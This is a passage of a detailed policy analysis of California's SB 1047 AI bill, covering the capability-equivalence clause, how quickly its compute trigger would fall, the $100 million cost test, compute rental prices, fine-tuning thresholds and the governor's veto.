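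Supporters of the bill also expected the clause to cover more over time. When the June amendments replaced it, Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the law had "previously strengthened over time" and would now weaken. He and the critics disagreed about whether the strengthening was a fault, which depends on how quickly the law would have strengthened and how much it would have cost the developers it came to cover.

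### How fast the trigger falls

Call the smallest amount of training compute at which the clause covers a model the trigger. If ordinary methods are E times as efficient as those of 2024, the trigger is 10^26 ÷ E. Suppose that efficiency doubles every d months. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d), so

trigger = 10^26 ÷ 2^(t/d).

The clause named only a year, so t is counted here from the end of December 2024.

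The usual figure for d in 2024 was about 8 months. It comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared how much compute language models from 2012 to 2023 had needed to predict text equally well. The data left a good deal of room, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The formula gives these triggers, in FLOP:

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
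|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |

At $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, the middle row falls from $35 million after one year to $4.4 million after three and about $550,000 after five. A seed-stage start-up can raise that much. In the top row the five-year figure is about $24,000, and in the bottom row about $5 million. (Compute also gets cheaper, which would lower all of these.)

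Within one study's margin of error, the five-year trigger varies by a factor of about 200. Later data don't necessarily narrow this range, because estimates of d depend heavily on what one measures. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, while the clause referred to benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning after the initial run can raise a model's mathematics score a great deal while barely changing its text prediction. An estimate based on the benchmark scores of models from 2025 or 2026 will therefore tend to give a shorter doubling time, at least for mathematics and programming. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers, shortens it further because the small model's compute total leaves out the operations that went into the large one.

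*thoughts on sb 1047* suggests that most benchmarks are easy to game, so some of the measured gain may not be real. Gaming would have made the compute needed to trigger the clause fall faster than the compute needed for the underlying abilities.

Scale can bias the estimate in the other direction. Some methods may save a large share of the compute in a very large training run but much less in a small one. Measuring progress on the largest models would then overstate the gains for small developers, who are the focus of the critics' argument.

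Different choices of this kind could plausibly put d at 4 months or 24. A start-up with $1 million to spend on computing could afford 10^24 FLOP at the same price. The trigger falls to that level after log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings of d months each. That takes a little over two years if d is 4 months, about four and a half years if d is 8, and more than thirteen years if d is 24. The critics were right that the trigger falls for any positive rate of progress, but nobody knew d well enough to say when it would reach a company of that size.

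The formula also assumes that every developer has the ordinary methods of the day. If the clause required each developer to consider its own methods, a start-up a year behind the leaders would have faced the previous year's trigger. The decline can't continue indefinitely, since a model must still process enough data to learn whatever the benchmarks test, so the smallest numbers in the table are less reliable than the others.

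The same arithmetic applies to the operators of large clusters, whose customer checks included identity, business purpose and payment details. Running at a third of its theoretical speed, the smallest cluster covered by this rule needs five weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP but under five hours to reach 5.5 × 10^23. By 2029, on the 8-month estimate, an operator would have had to check any customer who rented the whole cluster for an afternoon, or one percent of it for about 19 days, whether or not that customer was training a language model. The checks are not very burdensome, but they would have applied to many customers who had nothing to do with frontier AI.

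### Who made the argument

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected to the clause within days of the bill's introduction. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that a high compute threshold was supposed to confine the rules to companies that could afford them, and that the February text undid this by covering models with equal performance "regardless of the compute budget", so the bill applied to start-ups as well. He thought it would especially harm open-source AI, because developers who release their models for anyone to download compete on efficiency. New open models were matching GPT-3.5 almost weekly, he wrote, with a small fraction of its parameters.

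Ball's evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model with fewer weights does not necessarily take less compute to train. A model with a tenth of the weights and ten times the training data takes the same number of operations. Developers build such models largely because they cost less to run. Still, Ball read the February text correctly, because its equivalence clause applied regardless of training compute.

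Ball came closest to saying the bill would cover everything when he discussed a separate paragraph on models that fell short on a specific benchmark. He thought it might just be sloppy drafting, but that someone could apply it to all general-purpose models. Wiener deleted that paragraph on March 20, which removed the basis for this broadest version of the objection. Ball's narrower point about efficient newcomers still applied after the March rewrite. But he was mostly concerned with what the bill would do as soon as it took effect, and he did not describe a trigger that falls over time.

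Jeremy Howard's objection was broader and less specific. Howard runs the AI research lab Answer.AI and helped develop a method of training language models in stages that later models adopted. His personal submission to the bill's authors, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), called the definition of a covered model "extremely broad" and said it could cover many open-source models that posed minimal risk. He cited Section 22602(f) but didn't explain how a harmless open model would meet either of its tests. In April 2024 none did. Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) went through the definition in reply and found that it covered no open model then available, with Meta's largest Llama 3, still in training, as a possible first case. Howard's claim makes sense as a forecast if the amount of computing power that triggers the clause falls over time.

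He spent most of his submission comparing AI models to word processors and web browsers, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them, and arguing that legal liability for such tools would leave only big companies able to build them. On that view, any definition of a covered model that includes general-purpose software is too broad, and a fixed 10^26 threshold would only postpone the problem.

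Neil Chilson, another critic, argued that the clause was anti-competitive. Mowshowitz paraphrased him as saying its purpose was to ensure that someone who built a smaller model as good as the leaders' would not have lower compliance costs. If newcomers beat established companies by being more efficient, a rule based on performance takes away part of their advantage. Chilson's argument describes the clause's effect fairly but is less convincing about its purpose, because the effect would be the same if the drafters cared only about safety, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee had recorded a safety purpose.

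Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the clearest account of the mechanism. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said that better algorithms and cheaper computing would soon let models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP match "a 10^26 FLOP model of today". The threshold would then "quickly expand to cover many more models" than those of the technology giants. He gave no rate or date. The interview appeared on June 19, two weeks after the Assembly had deleted the clause, and his firm invests in the start-ups he was worried about. His argument still describes the spring text accurately.

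The interviewer's comparison with Apple's Macintosh G4 does not work. He said that the G4, a desktop computer of the 1990s, had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. At roughly a billion operations per second, the G4 would take 10^17 seconds, or about three billion years, to reach 10^26 FLOP. The better parallel is with rules that set a limit on a machine's speed, which ordinary machines later exceed. Under the equivalence clause, the performance of a 2024 model would have become ordinary in the same way.

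A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten took the argument furthest, predicting that within a limited number of years someone could train the equivalent of a hypothetical GPT-5 on "a large home rig". Eight chips like those in the earlier example perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. If the chips do not improve, then by the formula the trigger falls to that level in five years if efficiency doubles every 5 months, eight years if it doubles every 8, and fourteen years if it doubles every 14. Eight such chips would be extravagant for a home, but a university department could own them.

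One supporter of SB 1047 also wanted the clause removed. *thoughts on sb 1047* judged the bill pretty good overall but recommended a plain 10^26 FLOP threshold, mainly because algorithmic efficiency was improving considerably faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys. A fixed threshold would therefore keep covered models expensive for longer, which would keep small developers outside the law. The essay conceded that a 10^25 FLOP model might turn out to have hazardous capabilities and escape the law, but called this a reasonable trade-off. This is a stronger case against the clause than most of its opponents made, because it accepts the bill's purpose and still objects to a threshold that falls as algorithms improve.

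### Does the same ability carry the same risk?

In his Q and A, Mowshowitz granted that by 2027 smaller models might perform at the level of GPT-5, then a hypothetical future model, and that the bill would start to apply to many more companies. He also granted that perhaps none of those companies could honestly show that such a model was safe. He still did not think the definition was too broad. He argued that if models trained with 10^25 FLOP can do what larger ones can, the smaller number "does not change what they can do".

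This answers Chilson. A newcomer's efficiency may lower its computing bills, but it doesn't justify taking fewer precautions with a dangerous model. The industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar point from the other side when it told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, since small models could be more dangerous than large ones. If that is right, it counts against a fixed compute threshold at least as much as against the clause.

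But Mowshowitz's reply holds only if models at the 2024 reference level are dangerous. If they cannot help anyone cause mass casualties, neither can more efficient models with the same capabilities, and the clause would have extended safety duties to more developers every year for no benefit.

Mowshowitz argued that the paperwork was trivial compared with the cost of training, and that a company unable to do it could not afford the model either. That is surely right for a $100 million training run, but it stops being right as the trigger falls. If the bill's security measures, written protocol and testing cost a developer $2 million, that would be 2 percent of the cost of a $100 million run, 45 percent of a $4.4 million run, and more than three and a half times the cost of a $550,000 run. The April text scaled its civil penalties, but not the duties, to the cost of developing the model.

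The bill's definition of a hazardous capability posed a further difficulty. A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause certain grave harms that would be significantly harder to cause "without access to a covered model". This definition compared the model with a world that had no covered models. In 2025 that would have meant a world without a few exceptionally large models, but by 2030, with the clause in force, it would have meant a world without any AI as good as the best of 2024. A new model could then have counted as hazardous even if a dozen older ones were equally useful to a criminal, because the older ones were covered too.

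Mowshowitz noticed the problem with this baseline, though he did not connect it to the clause. He proposed a baseline in which people still had access to the covered models known to be safe, so that a developer would not be responsible for help anyone could already get from one of them. The bill's text had no such correction, and the need for one would have grown as the clause covered more models.

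### The limited duty exemption

Supporters responded to the worry about cost mainly by arguing that most covered models would have qualified for the limited duty exemption. To qualify, a developer had to rule out a hazardous capability, leaving a margin for safety and allowing for later modifications by others.

A developer that claimed the exemption after testing a finished model had already paid for the full safeguards during training. Developers could use the benchmark comparison before training, so it mattered much more to a small company. The new model had to be weaker on every relevant benchmark than an exempt model or a clearly harmless noncovered model, and no more capable than that model in general.

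*thoughts on sb 1047* describes how this was supposed to work. A few organizations, perhaps three, would train models that might be stronger than any exempt model. They would take the precautions, run the tests and, if the results were good, claim exemptions. Everyone else could point to one of those models, show that their own would be weaker, and file a form. The author expected the next generation of models above 10^26 FLOP to have no hazardous capabilities, so that exemptions would be common. On this account, the falling trigger would have covered many developers but required very little of most of them.

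Developers had to sign a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for the claim. Ball warned that a developer who was simply wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony, but perjury requires knowingly stating something false. The bill also separately protected developers who reported good-faith mistakes in time. Mowshowitz added that prosecutors hardly ever bring such cases, citing nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation together. Still, this may be less reassuring to a founder who has to sign than to a large company with a legal department.

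A developer also lost the exemption if its claim to it was unreasonable. Under the April text, this depended partly on whether a risk was foreseeable, which it was if the developer of a comparably powerful model, or one of several public bodies, had identified it before the new model's release. If one laboratory discovered that models at some level of capability could help with a cyberattack, every later developer at that level would have found it harder to claim an exemption. That seems right as safety policy, but it also meant that a small company's legal position could change during a training run because of someone else's experiment.

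The comparison was stricter than it sounds because a new model had to score lower than the exempt one on all benchmarks. Suppose the new model is somewhat weaker and has a 90 percent chance of scoring lower on any given benchmark. With ten benchmarks and independent results, its chance of scoring lower on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. *thoughts on sb 1047* suggested relaxing the word "all" for this reason. The rule would have been especially hard to meet for an efficient newcomer with uneven scores, like the company in the earlier example.

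The most serious weakness is that a developer whose model matched the 2024 reference level had nothing suitable to compare it with unless another model at or above that level was already exempt. Mowshowitz thought he could have given reasonable assurance for every model public in April 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, but those models were probably below the reference level. He also reported that Jessica Taylor, another commentator, did not see how any developer could promise in good faith that its protocol worked, since users could reliably get past models' safeguards through prompting.

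Leading companies did not have to claim the exemption. A large developer that already had the safeguards in place might have decided that claiming it wasn't worth the legal risk, which would have left smaller rivals without an exempt model to compare theirs with. Even if a suitable comparison existed, a start-up might not have known about it, because developers would have sent their certificates to the Frontier Model Division, and the bill did not expressly require the division to publish a list of exempt models.

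The exemption answers the critics' concern only if developers could have shown that models somewhat better than the 2024 reference level were safe. If a few had done so, the clause could have covered thousands of models while requiring only a certificate for each. If nobody could, every developer whose model reached that level would have had the full duties, regardless of the company's size or how many years had passed. Mowshowitz was content with that outcome, since models of uncertain safety would then have become cheap to make. A critic who thought the tests were impossible to pass would have expected the same outcome and regarded it as a ban.

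The exemption did not last much longer than the clause. An Assembly committee's analysis lists removing it among a later set of proposed amendments, and a note added to *thoughts on sb 1047* calls the change regrettable because it made the bill costlier without making anyone safer. Removing the exemption would have mattered much more with the equivalence clause still in place, because small developers would have lost their cheapest way to avoid the bill's requirements as the threshold for coverage fell towards them.

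### What would have stayed outside

Most businesses that work with AI adapt a model that someone else has trained, or build software around it, rather than train one from scratch. Either way, the result was a derivative model, exempt from the bill's requirements for training, testing and certification. The definition of a developer in the bill's April text also excluded end users and "an application developer using sourced models". A company that fine-tuned Llama for medical billing had no duties under the bill, and would have had none however far the trigger fell.

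The exclusion was too generous because it set no limit on how much further training a derivative model could have. Mowshowitz imagined a company that takes Meta's largest Llama 3, trains it with another 10^27 FLOP and produces a far more capable model. Under the bill's wording, the result could still count as a derivative model, which would make Meta responsible for it. He proposed that a model stop being derivative once the new training used 25 percent of the original compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever was lower. For an original model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit would have been 10^25 FLOP. Without a limit of this kind, a start-up could have avoided the equivalence clause by building on any open model instead of training one from scratch.

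That way out depended on good open models being available to start from. Before releasing a covered model that had no exemption, a developer had to take reasonable steps to stop people from using it to create a derivative that caused critical harm. It also had to set reasonable requirements for the developers of derivatives. A company that publishes its weights can do little about either. *thoughts on sb 1047* acknowledged that the bill in effect prevented the open release of models with hazardous capabilities. If few models at the 2024 reference level had obtained exemptions, Ball and Howard would have been partly right about open source, because people adapting models would have had fewer new ones to work with, even though they had no duties themselves.

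The clause also left out models that could not reach the 2024 reference level, such as spam filters, speech recognizers and small models for sorting photographs, which would not do well on tests of general performance in any year. Existing models such as GPT-3.5 kept whatever status they had, because the trigger depended on how a model had been trained, which could not be changed afterward.

The critics' claim that the clause would come to cover everything is only slightly exaggerated for new general-purpose models trained from scratch. Customers have little use for a general model several years behind the market, so nearly every developer of one would eventually have aimed at or above the 2024 reference level. On the 8-month estimate, a serious developer with a budget of a few million dollars would have been aiming that high by the end of 2027.

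It is less clear how many companies the clause would have covered. Mowshowitz expected few to want to compete with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the derivative-model rule gave other companies another reason to build on existing models. The clause could have covered almost all new general-purpose models but only a few dozen developers. Those developers would have included the kind of universities and start-ups that Wiener had promised to leave alone, and each improvement in training methods would have made his promise harder to keep.

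## The $100 million cost test that replaced the clause

At a town hall shortly before the June amendments, Wiener announced that the bill would soon cover only models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million to train, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, told the same audience that the definition targeted "an extraordinarily small number of companies". Transformer's report mentions only the new cost condition, but the June 5 text also deleted the equivalence clause.

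### The June 5 text

The California Legislature's June 5 version defines a covered model by a single test with two conditions. The developer must have trained the model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that much computing must cost more than $100 million at "average market prices of cloud compute", as the developer reasonably assesses them at the time of training. (Cloud compute is computing power that a company rents from a data center's owner, usually by the chip-hour.) The dollar figure would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, starting January 1, 2026.

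The test used market prices rather than what the developer actually paid. Large developers often own their chips or get them cheaply from a partner, so they could have recorded a low cost for a very large training run. The same amendments also based the bill's fines on average compute prices, which Mowshowitz welcomed as a way to prevent "Hollywood accounting", the film studios' practice of using accounting to hide profits.

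A developer could check both conditions before training without forecasting benchmark scores. Operators of large computing clusters also no longer had to guess how good a customer's methods were, because a model trained from scratch with less than 10^26 FLOP could no longer be covered.

The drafters missed a cross-reference, however. A developer could still claim the limited duty exemption before training if its model would score lower than a suitable comparison model on all benchmarks "relevant under subdivision (f)". Subdivision (f) defined a covered model, and without the equivalence clause it no longer mentioned benchmarks. Read literally, the benchmark test would have excluded no model, leaving only the separate requirement that the model have equal or lesser general capability. A court might instead have used the benchmarks described in the old definition. The problem ended with the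 removal of the exemption, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed at its June 18 hearing.

The June 5 text also fixed the baseline for hazardous capabilities by keeping exempt models in the comparison, much as Mowshowitz had proposed. The fix would have mattered most under the equivalence clause, which the same text removed.

### How much computing $100 million buys

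Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had estimated the price of 10^26 FLOP that March. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), he took Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and assumed that a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed. The run then needs

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that comes to $69.4 million, so $100 million would already have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. On that estimate, the cost condition was harder to meet than the compute condition from the day it appeared, and a developer could exceed 10^26 FLOP by up to about 40 percent without being covered. Mowshowitz, who cited Clark's estimate as $70 million, was more cautious and thought the price would likely fall below $100 million before the end of 2024.

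The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With Nvidia's older A100 chips, Clark estimated $119 million. At that price, every run above 10^26 FLOP also met the cost condition. His H100 figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, a compact number format. The chip is about half as fast with the more common 16-bit format, so the same calculation would give nearly $140 million. The bill counted operations equally, regardless of number format.

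Clark also multiplied his $69 million result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which raised it to $104 million. The bill did not specify whether such wasted computing counted. A model that took 10^26 useful FLOP to train, and 1.5 × 10^26 in total, was therefore covered only if the wasted computing counted.

### From "or" to "and"

The spring definition covered a model that met either of its tests, so the lower of two numbers decided whether a developer had duties:

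old trigger = the smaller of 10^26 and 10^26 ÷ E,

where E is how much more efficient training methods have become since 2024. The June definition required both conditions, so the higher number decided:

new trigger = the larger of 10^26 and $100 million ÷ the price of one FLOP.

Better training methods reduce the amount of computing needed to trigger the capability-equivalence clause. They do not change the amount needed to trigger the $100 million cost test, but they make the models just below that threshold more capable. Cheaper computing raises the cost test's threshold, because $100 million then buys more computing.

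The size of the reversal depends on how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast methods get more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million at the end of 2024, the price halves every two years, and efficiency doubles every 8 months. Four years later, methods are 2^6 = 64 times as efficient and computing costs a quarter as much.

| Rule | Compute that triggers it | Cost of that compute | Effective compute, by 2024 methods |
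|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $390,000 | 10^26 FLOP |
| Fixed 10^26 threshold | 10^26 FLOP | $25 million | 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Cost test | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP |

The costs are in constant dollars, so the inflation adjustment makes almost no difference. By the end of 2028, the cost test would leave out models with up to 256 times the effective compute at which the equivalence clause applies. Cheaper computing accounts for only a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 64 comes from better methods, which a fixed threshold would not have accounted for either.

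Under the same assumptions, the effective compute that $100 million buys doubles roughly every 6 months, because efficiency adds one doubling every 8 months and falling prices add one every 24 (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6). A developer could therefore match the effective compute of a $1 billion model for a tenth of the price after log2(10) × 6 months, or about 20 months. The cost test would have covered the developer that spent $1 billion, but not one that reached the same level two years later for less than $100 million.

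That arrangement is reasonable if the first developer's tests show no problems. If they show that the model can help someone build a weapon, the later developer's model probably can too, but the later developer would have had no duties under the bill. The equivalence clause would have covered both developers regardless of the test results.

### What compute prices have done since

For chips themselves, the price of a given amount of performance has been halving slightly faster than every two years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the cost test's trigger would rise to about 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP after four years.

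But the bill priced compute at rental rates, and those turned around in late 2025. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), as demand for AI services outran the supply of chips. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53, as reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). With Clark's 34.7 million chip-hours, these prices give the following results:

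| Price of an H100 for an hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (Clark's assumption, March 2024) | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.70 (October 2025, one-year contract) | $59 million | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $2.35 (March 2026, one-year contract) | $82 million | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $2.74 (October 2026, transactions) | $95 million | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
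| $3.53 (October 2026, advertised) | $123 million | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

For a developer renting H100s, the cost test would have been slightly stricter in October 2026 than when the Assembly adopted it. Mowshowitz had expected the opposite. In his August 2024 *Guide to SB 1047*, he was "very confident" that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. On H100s the cost was close to $100 million, though newer chips can do the same work in fewer hours.

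Newer chips have not always been cheaper to use. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for short-term, interruptible use of Nvidia's B200 at Amazon. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so 10^26 FLOP at that price would cost more than $200 million. By November, short-term B200 rents were 28 percent higher than in May and one-year contracts 22 percent higher, according to Silicon Data's figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply that autumn. Prices may still fall over the long run, but a year of shortage makes the smooth four-year projection look less certain.

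The range of prices also shows a gap in the drafting. "Average market prices" could refer to any chip, any contract length, and either advertised prices or what buyers actually pay. SemiAnalysis points out that most rental business happens under long, privately negotiated contracts, so posted prices can be a poor guide. A company planning a run of exactly 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s in October 2026 would have stayed outside the bill if it used the transaction index but come under it if it used the advertised median. The bill left the choice to the developer, as long as the assessment was reasonable. The June 18 committee amendments did fix the date, by using the price at the start of training.

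Mowshowitz had little sympathy for companies that close to the $100 million threshold, since they could leave themselves a modest buffer. His argument is reasonable, because the uncertainty about price is about a factor of two and affects developers spending around $100 million. The equivalence clause would have left far smaller companies to work out which benchmarks counted and how a hypothetical model would have scored on them.

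### Two opinions of the change

Wiener presented the amendment as relief for small developers. In a statement quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, he said the bill's focus on "well-resourced developers" left start-ups "free to innovate without any new burdens". MultiState, which tracks state legislation, said the equivalence clause was deleted because of concern that it would cover smaller models over time. It also reported that supporters of regulation thought the change weakened the bill's purpose and shortened its useful life.

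The Assembly privacy committee repeated the reassurance two weeks later, stressing in its analysis that the requirements applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power and that only a new law could change that figure. But the committee also wrote that the legislature might have to update the cost threshold if 10^26 FLOP came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved widely capable of critical harm. It thought a 10^25 FLOP model could one day be capable of such harm too, as training data and model designs improved.

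For most start-ups, deleting the clause mattered far more than adding the cost test. At 2024 prices, the 10^26 threshold alone would have excluded anyone spending less than about $70 million on a training run. The cost test adds protection as computing gets cheaper, and in the four-year example it helps developers spending between $25 million and $100 million on one model. Few of those developers are small businesses, and hardly any are university laboratories.

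Mowshowitz disliked the change for the same reason Wiener promoted it. "The AND, rather than an OR, makes my heart sink," he wrote. He expected the uncovered models to grow stronger as computing got cheaper and algorithms improved. But he agreed that nobody could now honestly claim the bill would affect academics or small firms, and he hoped the practical damage would be slight, since the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. A developer spending less would be behind the leaders and could probably have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway, so being outside the definition would only save it some paperwork.

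The committee's amendments removed the exemption. Without it, a developer just above the cost threshold had to meet every duty in the bill and one just below had none, even if their models were equally capable.

Two days after the amendment, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs were stepping up their campaign against the bill. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, written by opponents, dismissed that summer's revision as a $100 million threshold that "does little else". The analysis objected to criminal liability for statements that depended on an ambiguous definition of critical harm, and to an agency under political control. It also argued that the duty to prevent later modifications of a released model would make large open-source models hard to develop or use in California.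 Start-ups that built on such models had reason to care about that duty, even though their own training cost far too little for the bill to cover.

### Training an existing model further

The June 5 text also limited how much additional training a model could receive and still count as a derivative, which the spring drafts had not done. The limit was 25 percent of the original training compute, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 2 × 10^26. Developers had to give anyone who could fine-tune their models enough information to calculate the limit, which in practice meant disclosing their training compute.

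Mowshowitz had suggested the 25 percent figure, but with a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The June text left out the cap, so a company could have added 2 × 10^26 FLOP to a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the result would still have counted as a derivative model. At 2024 prices, the same amount of training from scratch would have produced a covered model.

The committee's amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed amount. A model created by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became a covered model in its own right, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. This removed the need to know the original's compute, but it said nothing clear about a company that started from a model below the threshold. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the company added another 9 × 10^25, the total was well over 10^26, yet the company had neither trained a model from scratch above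 the threshold nor fine-tuned a covered one. (SB 53 settles this point by counting the original training and the later training together.)

The committee also had a more basic doubt about the threshold. It made the original developer responsible for its model's safety until someone else had added nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee was not sure that anyone could guarantee safety through that much added training. According to leaked specifications cited in the analysis, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times less data. A threshold set in FLOP can divide responsibility between two companies that both do a lot of training, but it cannot identify when a safe model becomes dangerous.

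In August, Wiener added a cost condition for fine-tuning too. A new developer now had duties only if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the dollar minimum was permanent and that no agency could change it. He added that only the developer's own fine-tuning counted toward the thresholds, because an open model might already have been fine-tuned by an unknown amount before its release.

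At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $21 million, so the $10 million floor had no effect at first. It would have mattered only once 10^26 FLOP cost less than $33 million. In the four-year example, where 10^26 FLOP costs $25 million, the floor raises the fine-tuning threshold to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Fortune (2024) reported that by the end of August, Wiener was telling critics that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. This made the fine-tuning rule sound stricter than it was, because $10 million was only about half the cost of reaching the threshold.

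### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, partly because he thought it was too narrow. In his veto message, he described the central question as whether to set the threshold by cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of both. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might prove equally or more dangerous.

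Some of this criticism applied to every version of SB 1047, but the June amendment made the bill more open to it. Until then, the definition had not included cost, and a smaller model was covered if it was trained with enough compute to match the 2024 reference level. Wiener gave up that coverage to reassure start-ups, and almost four months later Newsom objected to a law that applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

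Newsom might still have vetoed the bill with the clause in it. He also objected that SB 1047 imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. The clause would have extended those standards to more models every year, regardless of how they were used. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and the clause would have covered the small developers whose innovation the critics were defending. Mowshowitz, responding to the veto, rejected the alternative of regulating use. He argued that once a dangerous system exists, nobody can enforce such rules on its users, let alone on the system.

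Newsom wanted a framework that was based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and could keep pace with the technology. Unlike the cost test, the equivalence clause adjusted automatically to better training methods. But its reference level was fixed in advance, so later evidence about which models were dangerous could not have changed it. Because the clause tested general performance, it would also have missed many of the specialized models that worried Newsom.

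## Who may change the definition, from SB 1047's agency to SB 53's annual review

A law can also keep up with better training methods if someone is responsible for revising its thresholds. The equivalence clause adjusted automatically, but each developer had to work out what it covered. An official who announces a new threshold every year saves developers that work, provided the official is allowed to set it low enough. SB 1047 gained such an official in June 2024, about two weeks after it lost the clause.

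### SB 1047's yearly regulation

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating two thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The first was the training compute that made a new model a covered model, initially 10^26 FLOP. The second was the amount of fine-tuning that turned a modified covered model into a new one, initially 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agency missed the first deadline, the initial thresholds stayed in force until it acted.

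The agency had to keep the definition in line with technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and aim it at models that posed a "significant risk" of critical harm. It also had to consider federal thresholds, outside comments, and the compute behind any covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable such harm. Because that last factor applied only to covered models, the agency did not have to consider the compute behind a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which was not covered. It could still have treated such a model as a technological development.

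A new regulation could have taken effect only after the Board of Frontier Models approved it. The Governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. No member could have had a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, which would have made the industry seat hard to fill. The board could have rejected the agency's numbers, but the bill gave it no power to write its own.

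The Assembly privacy committee had proposed the first version of this arrangement in June 2024, with a Frontier Model Division setting the thresholds under a five-member board. The committee wanted the board because the division would otherwise decide both which companies the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. It said the division's discretion was "considerably constrained", partly because the division could not change the $100 million cost threshold. The final text dropped the division, enlarged the board, and loosened the June standard, which had referred to models posing the "greatest risk".

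That constraint mattered more than the committee's analysis suggests. If training efficiency doubles every 8 months, the agency would have had to set a threshold of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2027 to keep the law at the 2024 reference level, as the equivalence clause did. A training run of that size costs about $9 million at Clark's price of $69 million for 10^26 FLOP. The law still would not have covered the model, because a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million.

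At Clark's price, lowering the threshold below 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP would have had no effect, because models trained with less compute would have failed the cost test. If 10^26 FLOP cost $140 million, as it did on his chip figures with 16-bit arithmetic, the agency could have lowered the threshold to about 7 × 10^25 before further cuts stopped having an effect. It could have raised the threshold as far as the evidence justified. The agency could therefore release developers from the law but could bring in very few new ones. It had more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold, since the $10 million minimum corresponded to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at Clark's price, a little under half the starting figure.

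The agency also could not change what the law measured. The updated definition had to contain two compute thresholds, so switching to a capability test would have required a new statute.

### What the governor's experts recommended

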